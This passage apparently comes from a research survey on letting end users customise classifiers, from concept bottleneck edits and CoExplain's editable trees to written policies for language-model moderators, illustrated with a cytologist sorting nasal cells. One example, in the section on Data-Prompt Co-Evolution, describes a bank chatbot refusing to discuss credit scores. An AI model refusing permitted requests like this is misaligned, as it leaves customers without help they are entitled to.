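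The last formula requires both granules and redness. If the red cells are the 120 that the model originally called eosinophils, the formula keeps 72 of the 80 correct calls and 4 of the 40 false ones, for a total of 4 + 3 × 28 = 88. It misses every pale eosinophil but is still the best of the three, because requiring redness removes most of the granule detector's mistakes. Identifying it as the best requires knowing how often the detector is wrong, as well as the weights.

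The two kinds of edit also differ in how long they last. Changing an attribute's value affects only one cell, like overriding its label but one step earlier. The next red neutrophil goes through the same g and f unless someone uses the log to retrain the granule detector. Changing a weight affects every later cell, so it customises the model.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a user study in which people made lasting edits to a model. In each of nine scenarios, participants saw the ten attributes that counted most towards a category and removed any they thought would hinder the model on new images. According to a summary by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, the participants' choices worked better than removing attributes at random and almost as well as retraining the model.

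### What software gains by supplying the true values

Most evidence for editing attributes comes from experiments without users, in which software replaces the model's estimates with the true values from the dataset. In Koh and colleagues' X-ray test, supplying two true attributes cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a four-grade scale. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that careful human studies are needed to show this. They call their results for classifying birds optimistic, because the software never got an attribute wrong and every bird of a species had the same attributes in the dataset.

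*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck and passes it to a text classifier. Adding one attribute to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the categories the model most often got wrong. But software made these edits by taking the attribute from the correct category, so each edit required the right answer in advance.

Skirzyński and colleagues varied the quality of the corrections. They generated pictures of two invented types of robot, which differ in body parts such as feet and knees. They wrote the rule that assigns the types, so they knew which attributes mattered. The corrections came from the true values, from a simulated expert who was right about each attribute 80% of the time, or from a language model given the picture. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy on this task. The table gives the results for a standard concept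 bottleneck model.

| Attributes in the model | No corrections | All checked, true values | All checked, 80% expert | All checked, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that determine the type | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Those people would list from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same list, with training labels from software | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |

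With the right attributes and perfect corrections, the bottleneck model beat the ordinary network. The simulated expert scored highest, 88.6%, when it checked only one uncertain attribute per robot. Checking all of them gave 86.0%, probably because the expert replaced more correct estimates with wrong ones.

The second list covered only six of the ten foot shapes because the other four were missing from the training sample, and 40% of the test robots had one of those four. Even with every listed attribute corrected, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. A user cannot correct an attribute that the model lacks, so the cytologist would have nothing useful to edit if the vendor's list included cell size and redness but not granules.

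In the last row, true corrections made the model much worse. The cause is leakage, meaning the estimates carry information beyond the attributes they are named after. An estimate of 0.71 for granules instead of 0.62 might partly reflect the shape of the nucleus, and f can learn to use that difference. Replacing the estimate with 1 removes the extra information. To check this, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own estimates to 0 or 1. This changed none of its yes-or-no answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount.

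Koh and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem when they compared training f on true attribute values with training g and f together. Models whose f had learned from true values gained most from corrections. When they trained g and f together and put too much weight on the final grade, replacing predicted attributes with their true values slightly increased the error. A vendor that tunes its model only for accurate labels may therefore make it less responsive to a cytologist's edits.

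A lasting edit can also make one-off corrections less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues set the weight on knees to zero, as a user might, because the model detected knees no better than chance. This raised accuracy without corrections. But knees did help determine a robot's type, so correcting every attribute now raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight before the edit.

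### What people gain

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) used people instead of the software in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each examined ten photographs of skin lesions, either melanomas or harmless growths called seborrhoeic keratoses. A concept bottleneck model gave a label and estimates for 22 attributes, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider from 0 to 1. The model labelled 70% of the study's photographs correctly.

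Seven of the twelve moved a slider, making 93 edits, of which only 14 changed the model's label. The researchers classed 45 of the edits as exploration, such as moving a slider partway or more than once to see what happened, so the other 79 edits can't simply be counted as failures. The edits generally maintained or improved the attributes' accuracy, but mostly did not improve the labels. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gave weight to different attributes from the ones the experts cared about, much as the invented formula gives too much weight to redness.

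Each expert diagnosed ten photographs. Those who edited attributes got 55 out of 70 right (78.6%), and those who didn't got 39 out of 50 right (78.0%). The difference is far from statistically significant, and the experts chose whether to edit, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Furby and colleagues also recruited 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play blackjack with advice from a model. The attributes described the cards, for example the total of the player's hand. Some participants saw only the suggested move, some also saw the attributes, and some could edit them. Seeing the attributes improved play, but being able to edit them did not significantly improve it further. Of the 52 people who could edit the attributes, 23 did. They made 243 edits, 29 of which changed the suggested move.

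Editing may have helped when the model was less accurate. Among people who had a less accurate model and no heatmaps, those who edited chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who could have edited but didn't. With a nearly perfect model, editors did worse than non-editors, at 83.8% compared with 86.6%. There were only 13 people in each of the two model groups, counting both editors and non-editors.

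In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) criticise the small groups, the choice of blackjack and the use of sliders for attributes that are either present or absent. They ran two larger studies, with 705 participants after exclusions. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using attributes such as "time pressure". The other told two species of sparrow apart, using attributes such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten cases, of which the model got eight right. The table shows how often the participants were right.

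| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and attributes | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable attributes | 83% | 83% |

Being able to edit added almost nothing to accuracy on average, partly because about a third of the people who could edit never did. When Bogani and colleagues left those people out, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the label. The same exclusion made no difference for the emails, which suggests that the sparrow result doesn't merely reflect keener participants. People in the sparrow study were also more likely to change attributes the model had got wrong (33%) than those it had got right (5%).

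Bogani and colleagues conclude that editing helps when users find the task hard, can easily see the attributes and actually use the controls. The sparrow task met the first two conditions, because most people can see a striped chest without knowing which species has one. The cytologist can see the granules but also knows which cell type they indicate, so typing in the label is more direct than correcting an attribute to reach it. Editing attributes would be more useful to an assistant who can recognise granules but not cell types.

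It could also help divide the work between a model and a person. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to decide whether completed Sudoku grids were valid, with one attribute for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The models had to be 99% accurate on the grids they decided, and passed the rest to a person. With blurry images, a standard bottleneck model decided 59% of the grids alone. When a simulated person checked up to three attributes on each grid the model had passed on, the share it decided rose to 71%. Checking three rows is less work than checking a whole grid, but checking a cell for granules isn't obviously less work than naming the cell.

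### Adding attributes to an existing black box

The clinic's current classifier has no bottleneck. An engineer could look for granules in its activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute for each image. A common tool for this is a probe, a small model trained to predict an attribute from the activations. Koh and colleagues found that probes on ordinary networks predicted attributes less accurately than bottleneck models did. They also thought it unclear how anyone could use a probe to change a network's information about one attribute without changing the others.

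Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a way to do so. They split the network at an inner layer, where an image has the activations z. An engineer trains a probe q on a small set of images labelled for their attributes. When the user enters new attribute values c′, the software searches for new activations z′ that minimise

λ × L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).

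The first term is small when the probe's output for z′ matches the user's values, and the second is small when z′ is close to the original activations, z. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The rest of the network then computes a label from z′ instead of z.

This can fail for the same reason as the edit to the two-attribute formula. Suppose the inner layer has two activations, z₁ and z₂, and the probe detects granules when z₂ is above 1. The rest of the network computes z₁ + 0.1 × z₂ − 1.5 and outputs "eosinophil" if the result is positive. A red neutrophil has the activations (2, 1.5), which give 0.65, so the network labels it an eosinophil. The cytologist says that it has no granules, and the software moves it to the nearest point where the probe no longer detects them, (2, 1). The result is 0.6, so the label stays the same, because the network gives little weight to z₂ even though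 it carries the information about granules.

Something like this may have happened with real chest X-rays. Laguna and colleagues tested networks that decided whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, using specific findings from radiologists' reports as the attributes. Supplying the true findings did not improve the networks' answers. The researchers then retrained the layers after the split to give better answers when the attributes were correct. Corrections then helped, and by more than in a concept bottleneck model trained from the start. The retrained networks were also slightly better at ranking X-rays without corrections.

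The method needs far fewer attribute labels than building a bottleneck model does. In one experiment on artificial data, corrections still had a clear effect when the labelled set was cut to 0.5% of its original size. When human labels are lacking, a model that compares images with descriptions can label the attributes instead, although the robot experiment shows that software-generated labels can be very poor.

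However, someone has to read and replace the numbers inside the network, so even a service that accepts examples for retraining is not enough. The clinic would need an engineer and a copy of the model. Even after the engineer has prepared the model, each of the cytologist's edits affects only one cell, and only the engineer's retraining changes the classifier permanently. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist could simply override a prediction, but they expect editing to be most useful when the link between the attributes and the answer is too complicated for the user to work out.

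### From a network to a tree and back

CoExplain, the tool presented in *Editable XAI*, lets users change how the attributes combine. They edit a decision tree with tests such as "is redness at least 6?", and the software builds a neural network from the tree in three stages.

The software first distils the existing network into a tree by running the network on many cases and training the tree to reproduce the network's answers, including any wrong ones. The tree is an approximation, but in the paper's tests it agreed with the network on about 97% of cases.

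The user then edits the tree or writes a new one, and the software converts it into a network, a step called parsing. Suppose the cytologist writes a tree that first tests whether redness is at least 6. If not, the tree labels the cell "neutrophil". If so, it tests whether granularity is at least 4, and labels the cell "eosinophil" for yes and "neutrophil" for no. Each test becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no", which output 1 or 0. The next layer joins two conditions p and q with "and" by computing max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. The last layer joins paths that lead to the same label by adding their outputs and capping the total at 1.

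A red neutrophil with redness 8 and granularity 2 passes the redness test and fails the granularity test. The eosinophil output is max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The path "red but not granular" gives max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the neutrophil output is 1, and the network's classification matches the tree's.

*Editable XAI* describes this conversion as exact, which is true when each test outputs 1 or 0. But training requires smooth changes, so CoExplain replaces each abrupt yes or no with the sigmoid curve σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where t is how far the value lies above the threshold. A cell with redness 6.1 and granularity 4.1 passes both tests by 0.1, so the tree classifies it as an eosinophil. In the network, each "yes" is σ(0.1) ≈ 0.525 and each "no" is about 0.475. The eosinophil output is 0.525 + 0.525 − 1 = 0.05, while the neutrophil output is 0.475, so the network classifies the cell as a neutrophil.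 A steeper curve would make such disagreements rarer, but a user's choice of threshold matters most in these borderline cases.

Finally, the user can ask the software to improve the tree by retraining the network. In the more cautious mode, only the thresholds change, so "redness at least 6" might become "redness at least 6.4". In the other mode, the software can also add, remove and rearrange tests, using spare neurons that it included for this purpose. Retraining reduces a loss with three parts:

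L = L_data(ŷ, y) + λ_b × L_behaviour(ỹ, ỹ′) + λ_t × L_topology(d̂, d)

The first part penalises the network when its output ŷ differs from the correct label y. The second penalises differences between the outputs of the user's tree, ỹ′, and those of a new tree, ỹ, which the software distils from the retrained network. The third is meant to keep the new tree close to the user's, as measured by d, the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Training cannot use this count directly, so a small additional model estimates it as d̂. As printed, though, the third part penalises only the error in that estimate, so a large distance would add no penalty if it were estimated accurately.

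Users set λ_b and λ_t with two sliders, labelled similarity of predictions and similarity of structure. They can also lock a threshold. The software shows its version next to the user's, and users can accept all or some of the changes.

### A study with 43 participants

Forty-three people aged 19 to 30, recruited through a university mailing list, took part in a study of CoExplain. Each participant worked on three tasks: predicting whether a person has a high income, whether a house is expensive, and whether a patient has heart disease. Fifteen people could only read the model's tree, 14 could edit a tree by hand, and 14 could edit one with the software's help.

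The researchers split each dataset in two so that the users and the model would disagree. They split the income and heart disease datasets by sex and the house dataset by age. They trained the model on one part, the original data. From the other part, the guideline data, they derived a short rule and gave it to the participants as background knowledge. Participants who could edit started from this rule rather than the model's own tree.

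| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing by hand gained about 22 percentage points on the guideline data and lost 19 on the original data. The software's help recovered about half of that loss and halved the editing time. On the guideline data, the averages for the different interfaces were far apart, but the overall effect of interface type was not statistically significant, and the results varied strongly between tasks. People who could edit were also much better at predicting the model's decisions. For heart disease, those who edited by hand correctly predicted 89% of decisions without looking at the tree, compared with 61% for people who could only read it, which is to be expected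 when people have written the rules themselves.

The gain on the guideline data is less impressive than it looks, because participants had received a rule derived from those data and could probably have done well by copying it without understanding it. The study shows that people can move a model towards a rule they already have, but not that their own knowledge improves the model. In an earlier study of 14 people using a basic editor, most participants preferred rules that followed their own reasoning, even though the guideline rules were more accurate. Participants also had trouble choosing thresholds, a task CoExplain's cautious mode was designed to do.

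*Editable XAI* also compares editing with labelling. On the heart disease data, a simulated user who labelled examples according to the guideline needed 148 labels to match the average CoExplain user. At an assumed 6.6 seconds per label, labelling would take 16.3 minutes, compared with 3.4 minutes for editing. Writing a rule down is quicker than labelling examples for someone who can already state the rule, but a cytologist who recognises a cell type and can't say how would not save that time.

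Each task had only four or five attributes, all of them ready-made columns in a table. The researchers limited the trees to four levels so that participants could follow them. To use CoExplain on cell images, the clinic would first need software that measured redness and granularity for every cell. The developers tried something similar with heart recordings, using existing software to measure features such as the duration of each wave, then turning the nine steps of a textbook method into nine connected trees. This demonstration involved no users, and it benefited from decades of agreement about what to measure in a heart recording.

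### The old model or a new one

Customising a classifier leaves most of the original model's computation in place. Changing a weight in a bottleneck model clearly counts as customising, because g still predicts attributes from the images as before. CoExplain is a less clear case, because it builds the new network from the user's tree and keeps none of the old network's weights.

One could argue that a model remains the same model as long as it behaves the same way, even if its weights are replaced. If the cytologist changes one threshold in the tree distilled from the old model, nearly all the answers stay the same, and she would naturally say that she had adjusted the classifier. What she learned about its strengths and weaknesses would largely still apply.

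The participants in the study built replacements for the original model, although the interface presented the work as editing an explanation. They started from the guideline rule, so neither the weights nor the starting tree came from the original model. The hand-edited models also behaved differently. Their accuracy on the original data differed from the original model's by 19 percentage points, so they must have disagreed with it on at least 19% of cases.

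Even a user who starts from the distilled tree changes more than she intends. If the tree agrees with the old network on 97% of cells, replacing that network with one built from the tree changes about 30 labels in every 1,000 before she edits anything. Some of these changes may be improvements. To separate them from the effects of her edit, the clinic would have to run the same cells through the old network, the network built from the unedited tree and the network built from her edited tree.

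## Giving a classifier written instructions

CoExplain needs measurements that the clinic doesn't have, but the cytologist can state her rule in a sentence: a red cell without distinct granules is not an eosinophil. Large language models can classify items using a sentence like this. The user describes in ordinary language what belongs in a category, and the software sends this description, called a policy, to the model with each item.

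### Changing the text instead of the weights

An ordinary classifier learns from examples that people have labelled according to a policy, but it "never actually sees the safety policy" (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). It infers the policy from what the labelled examples have in common. If the policy changes, developers have to relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

A conventional classifier computes a label y = f_θ(x), where x is the item and θ stands for the model's weights, which retraining changes. A language model that classifies by a written policy P computes y = f_θ(P, x), so the user can change how it classifies by editing P, without changing θ. The new text applies to every item from then on, and the user can undo the change by restoring the old text. This works even at the lowest level of access, where the user sees only the labels, provided that the model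 accepts text.

The model receives one string containing the policy, the item and a request for an answer. It splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. If the policy specifies a 1 or a 0 as the answer, the next token is the label. Reasoning models first write intermediate steps, and their answer depends on those steps as well as the original string.

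A written policy and an if-then rule both apply to later cases, but software checks a rule's condition exactly, whereas a model has to interpret a policy. A rule that removes comments containing "idiot" will miss "moron". A policy against insults will probably catch both, but may also remove friendly teasing. Unlike a label, which applies to one case, a policy states a general instruction. When a cytologist labels one cell a neutrophil, the training procedure has to infer which other cells her answer applies to, but in a policy she can specify them herself.

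### A policy for the nasal cells

Suppose the clinic uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to recheck every cell that its classifier labels an eosinophil. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a model that classifies text, recommends four parts for a policy: an instruction, definitions, criteria and a few examples close to the boundary. The cytologist follows this pattern:

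> Answer 1 if the cell is an eosinophil and 0 if it is not. Granules are small, separate grains inside the cell body. Answer 1 if the cell contains distinct red granules. Answer 0 if the cell is red but has no distinct granules. For example, a cell packed with red grains is a 1, and a smooth, evenly red cell is a 0.

Any colleague would understand this policy, but it doesn't settle how to label a red cell that is out of focus. If the cell is an eosinophil, "contains" favours a 1 because the granules are there, but "distinct" favours a 0 because nobody can see them clearly. The cytologist would probably look at the shape of the nucleus, which her policy doesn't mention.

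Suppose 20 of the 120 cells are out of focus, 12 of them eosinophils and 8 neutrophils. Among the 100 sharp cells, the model keeps all 68 eosinophils and wrongly keeps 4 of the other 32. The result then depends on how the model treats the blurred cells.

| Treatment of blurred cells | Eosinophil calls | Correct | False | Precision | Recall | Cost (miss = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers 0 | 72 | 68 | 4 | 94% | 68% | 100 |
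| Model answers 1 | 92 | 80 | 12 | 87% | 80% | 72 |
| Model sends them to the cytologist | 84 | 80 | 4 | 95% | 80% | 64 |

Under the first reading, the clinic is no better off, since the original errors also had a weighted total of 100. Under the second, the same policy is clearly worth having. To get the third result, the cytologist has to add a sentence, such as "answer 'review' if the cell is too blurred to judge", and check 20 cells by hand. OpenAI recommends including an option like this for ambiguous cases and advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". But "too blurred" is also open to interpretation, so the new sentence limits the uncertainty to a smaller group of cells but doesn't remove it.

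### Labels, rules and prompts compared

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2025), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, tested whether people without programming experience can write instructions that work. They asked 37 people, mostly undergraduates, to imagine that their YouTube videos on gun control had gone viral and drawn many comments. Each participant marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", and the researchers used these labels to test that participant's filters. Participants then built a filter in each of three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each.

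With the first tool, they labelled comments selected by active learning. With the second, they wrote rules listing phrases that a comment had to include or leave out, and the software suggested similar phrases. With the third, they wrote instructions (prompts) for a language model and could add examples. The table shows how, on average, the finished prompt filters differed from those built with the other two tools.

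| Measure | Prompts compared with labels | Prompts compared with rules |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | +0.141 | +0.105 |
| Recall | +0.205 | +0.232 |
| Precision | +0.074 (not significant) | −0.023 (not significant) |
| Accuracy | −0.003 (not significant) | +0.001 (not significant) |

Prompts led on F1 because they caught more of the unwanted comments, but they did not improve accuracy. Participants wanted to remove about 35 in every 100 comments. As an invented example, suppose one filter removes 28 of 100 comments, 14 of them unwanted, and another removes 44, 22 of them unwanted. Both have a precision of 50%. The second catches eight more unwanted comments, which gives it higher recall (63% against 40%) and a higher F1 score (0.56 against 0.44). But it also wrongly removes eight more comments, so both have an accuracy of 65%.

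The prompt filters also improved fastest. On average, they reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes, but then progress stalled. Precision levelled off or fell slightly because participants tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment and seldom narrowed their existing descriptions. The rule filters kept catching more comments throughout the 15 minutes, so the prompt filters' lead shrank from 0.155 at five minutes to 0.105 at the end. The gap might have been smaller still if participants had spent an hour with each tool.

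Participants often knew what was wrong with a prompt filter but not how to fix it. One couldn't get the model to distinguish threats from comments that merely contained "shoot" or "kill". Another found that a filter against harmful descriptions had removed "Jessica is the best". A third pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the model still let it through. Some participants listed forbidden words or added more and more examples, effectively writing rules and labels inside the prompt.

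Participants did not prefer prompts overall, despite the better scores. Labelling was easiest for people who had only an intuition about what they disliked, and they rated it the least demanding method. Rules suited narrow topics, such as news about a particular bombing, while prompts suited preferences that were general but clear. Prompts also spared people some unpleasant reading, since participants reviewed an average of 53 comments with them and about 130 with each of the other tools. One participant who preferred rules said that with prompts "you don't know what's going on".

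The study compares complete tools, so the prompts may have done better partly because they were given to a 2023 version of GPT-4, while the labels trained a much simpler classifier. Participants also built their classifiers from scratch, whereas the cytologist is modifying an existing one. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may apply less in that situation, where people first have to understand how the existing classifier separates the classes.

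### Tests on current models

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several models far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023 on posts from the social network Bluesky, using the network's own policy. The researchers judged 2.7% of 1,000 randomly chosen posts to be unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3.5, found 67% of these, and 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe, for an F1 score of 0.60. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. Bluesky's existing moderation system flagged no safe posts but found only 12% of the unsafe ones, and scored 0.22.

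With only a short description of each category, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Showing Gemini 3.5 earlier moderation decisions instead of the policy worked almost as well, with an F1 score of 0.59, but took about three times as much time and money. Many of the posts included pictures, so written policies can evidently guide the classification of images as well as text.

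This test measures how well models apply a policy that professionals wrote. It doesn't show whether a better model would help an untrained author get past the five-minute stall. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes like removing "Jessica is the best", but it can't determine which of two reasonable meanings the author intended.

### Help with revising a policy

Two research groups have built tools for this later stage. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) divides a filter into a general description, a list of what to catch, a list of what to leave alone and four examples. The software classifies each comment five times, in shuffled batches, and uses the majority result. A split vote suggests that the description is unclear, so the software asks the user to label that comment. When the user later finds mistakes, she can pick one and explain it, or look at groups of similar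 mistakes. A language model then proposes small edits to the filter, and she chooses among them.

In a laboratory study, 16 students used Promptimizer and also saw the results of a fully automatic method, which rewrote the filter using only their original labels. Three rounds of revision with Promptimizer raised the average F1 score from 0.710 to 0.756. The automatic method, starting from the same filters, reached 0.749, so the students' involvement made no measurable difference. The students still believed that Promptimizer had improved their filters more, and all 16 preferred it. They valued being able to choose which mistakes to fix.

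Ten YouTube creators then used the method for three weeks in a tool called Puffin. They made 41 filters: 23 for unwanted comments, such as spam and personal attacks, and 18 for comments they wanted to find, such as ideas for videos. Since the study required at least one new filter a week, the total is weak evidence of how many they would have made unprompted. Six creators wanted to keep using the tool or were already doing so. Most of the others had few enough comments to read them all.

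Filters failed when the right answer depended on information outside the comment, and rewording the instructions could not fix this. One creator tried to remove comments unrelated to the video, but the model had no information about the video. Another's filter against personal attacks caught two viewers insulting each other, when she only wanted to catch attacks on herself. In the clinic, a policy that mentioned the patient's allergies would fail in the same way unless the software sent the patient's record with the image. Puffin also cost $20 to $30 per creator per week in fees for the language model, again the 2023 version of GPT-4.

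In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026), users build a set of test cases while they revise the prompt. The software generates inputs that the current prompt may not handle well. When the user marks an answer as wrong and explains why, the software produces three similar cases to check whether the same reason applies. It then suggests a new wording for the prompt and runs the old and new versions on every case collected so far. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's chatbot refuses to discuss credit scores because the customer has also mentioned applying for jobs. The user explains that such questions are still about banking, and that explanation becomes a line in the prompt.

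Sixteen students spent ten minutes writing moderation prompts with this tool and ten minutes with a plain editor. With the tool, they collected an average of 14 test cases instead of 8, and their prompts agreed better with their own judgements on 20 new comments (average F1 of 0.69 against 0.56). The study used Gemini 2.5 models. All the students had taken a course in AI or had equivalent experience, so a cytologist might need more help. The plain editor also had no AI assistance, so the result doesn't show whether the growing test set or the suggested wordings helped more. In a separate test with simulated users, most of the gain came in the first round, and accuracy levelled off at about 59% by the seventh.

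A language model can also write the first draft of the instructions. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web to turn a one-sentence definition into a full policy. The researchers tested these drafts on an advertising company's ads, each containing text and a picture. For exploitative ads, the draft did almost as well as the company's own policy, with an F1 score of 0.908 against 0.920. For financial claims, the draft scored only 0.597 against the company policy's 0.833, because the right answers depended on the company's own compliance rules. The clinic would have a similar problem, because an agent could find a textbook description of an eosinophil on the web but not what stain batch 12 does to neutrophils, which only the cytologist knows.

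### Models trained to follow policies

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. General-purpose language models learn to follow all kinds of instructions, but these were trained specifically to classify text by whatever policy the user supplies. Both write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it. OpenAI had already built a similar model for its own use, which it trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements about how a policy applied.

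OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and needs a lot of computing power. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that its internal model should examine more closely. Even so, this kind of reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing in some of its recent launches. The clinic's plan to recheck 120 cells instead of all 1,000 also reserves closer examination for selected cases.

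OpenAI found in early tests that policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, several times the length of the cytologist's draft. The models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but too much text may confuse them. Accuracy also drops slightly when one prompt contains several policies.

A model can take a policy as input and still largely ignore it. Majumdar and colleagues found this with Llama Guard, a model that specialises in a fixed list of harms. On random Bluesky posts, it scored 0.14, while the general model it was based on scored 0.44, and giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model so that it can't succeed without using the policy. The training set pairs the same piece of content with several policies that require different answers. For example, a comment that belittles a group without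 threatening it breaks a broad policy on hate speech, but not one that bans only threats of violence. A model that ignored the policy would give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

This works only if each policy gives a clear answer for each comment. To find unclear wording, the researchers had a language model paraphrase a policy. Labelling software then applied both versions to the same comments, and people examined those that received different labels. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9. The cytologist could use the same test. If two paraphrases of her policy produced different labels for blurred cells, she would know that the policy failed to cover those cells. She would learn less from matching labels, because the software could make the same mistake with both versions.

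The finished model, CoPE, has 9 billion weights, runs on a single consumer graphics card and outputs a 0 or a 1. On hate speech it scored 0.91, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. On harassment it scored 0.73, and GPT-4o scored far lower. Most of the test sets came from the same labelling process as the training data, which may have favoured CoPE. On a hate speech test set from outside that process, the two models tied at 0.84. The researchers tested only English text and acknowledge that the method may not suit highly subjective categories, for which nobody can write a policy that everyone would apply the same way.

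### Sorting user feedback at Google

Google researchers who study how people use its products have tried both training classifiers and writing descriptions. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (Maddock, Leitner and Wu, 2026) describes a project that began in late 2022 to sort the thousands of comments that users type into surveys. The first system let each team train its own classifiers with tools that automated much of the technical work. Few teams adopted it, because labelling enough examples took at least as long as sorting the comments by hand, and someone with technical knowledge still had to train and check each classifier.

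In the second system, a researcher gives Gemini a name and a description for each category. The description of "Poor performance", for instance, lists complaints such as slowness, bugs and features that don't work. One product team checked the results against comments that a researcher had already sorted, looked at the disagreements and adjusted the wording. Most of the effort went into refining the categories, and people who had never trained a model could take part.

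Maddock et al. acknowledge several drawbacks. The language model is often less accurate than a trained classifier and may label the same comment differently on different occasions. Teams still need a labelled test set before they trust the results, which uses up some of the time saved, and someone still has to write a small amount of code to start a new system. The paper reports no accuracy figures, so it is better evidence that colleagues will write descriptions than that the descriptions work well.

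### Whether this closes the gap

Esposito and colleagues argue that existing methods don't let end users refine an opaque model in use. Written policies seem to make this possible. Unlike an override, a policy changes the model's later answers. The user can revise it after deployment without programming or finding a named value for a rule to test. Google's researchers did all this without changing the model's weights. Fischer's complaint that communities cannot modify centrally trained models is also somewhat weaker if communities can get what they need by describing it.

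Users can read the policy they give a model, but they can't see how the model interprets it. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He and Brandt, 2026) studied models that classify political events using a codebook, a long policy that defines each category. Fuller guidance raised the average F1 score across categories from 0.457 to 0.633. But reversing the order of the entries, without changing the definitions, changed 21.2% of the answers on a sample of 312 cases. A user who improved a definition and also moved it up the page couldn't tell which change had affected the results.

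A model may also rely on what it already associates with a category's name. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by swapping definitions between categories, which in the clinic would mean putting the description of a neutrophil under the heading "eosinophil". On news reports of protests, Mistral 7B, a small model, followed the new definitions in 10.75% of cases and kept to the original categories in 55.8%. Further training on labelled examples improved its ordinary test scores but made it keep to the original categories even more. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model is following its written definitions.

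Swapped definitions are an extreme test, and these were small, older models. Mishra and colleagues note that they did not test whether a model will accept a new boundary for a familiar category, which is what the cytologist wants. Their results do suggest that she should choose her examples carefully, because models followed the swapped definitions much more often when the examples in the prompt were labelled to match. Pasting in old cells that the vendor had labelled differently could make the model less likely to follow her policy.

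Asking the model to explain its decisions is of limited help. Majumdar and colleagues had models cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported each decision. Two open models each left about half of the policy's 177 rules uncited, and when they disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different rules. A moderator could use the citations to find a passage that needs rewriting, but like any post-hoc explanation, they may misstate how the model decided. Looking inside the model is not an easy alternative. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) leaves out attention weights, which measure how strongly a model connects one word with another, because earlier research found that they don't consistently reflect how the model reaches a decision.

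The cytologist arguably doesn't need to understand the model completely. She can't see how a human colleague interprets her instructions either, and clinics manage by checking a new colleague's work. They could check a model's work too. But a model may change one answer in five when somebody reorders the pages of instructions, which she wouldn't expect of a colleague.

Written instructions make it much easier for non-specialists to change a classifier, but their effects are less predictable than those of simpler methods. Raising the threshold for eosinophils can only remove eosinophil calls, and a rule about stain batch 12 can't affect slides from batch 13. But adding a sentence about blurred cells might also change the model's answers for sharp ones.

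### Why a fixed image classifier can't use a policy

The cytologist could type her policy P into the clinic's software, but the classifier computes f_θ(x) from the pixels of an image x and has no input for text. A developer could add one, but would then have to train the network to connect words with what it detects in images, which would amount to building a new model.

Image classifiers that accept text may still be tied to the categories they learned. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives the example of LlavaGuard, an image-safety model that its developers advertise as configurable but trained and tested only within a single policy. Good results on that policy don't show that it would follow a different one.

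The clinic could replace its classifier with a vision-language model but would then lose the vendor's work on nasal cells. Rechecking only the cells labelled as eosinophils would keep the old classifier but would not find the 20 eosinophils it missed.

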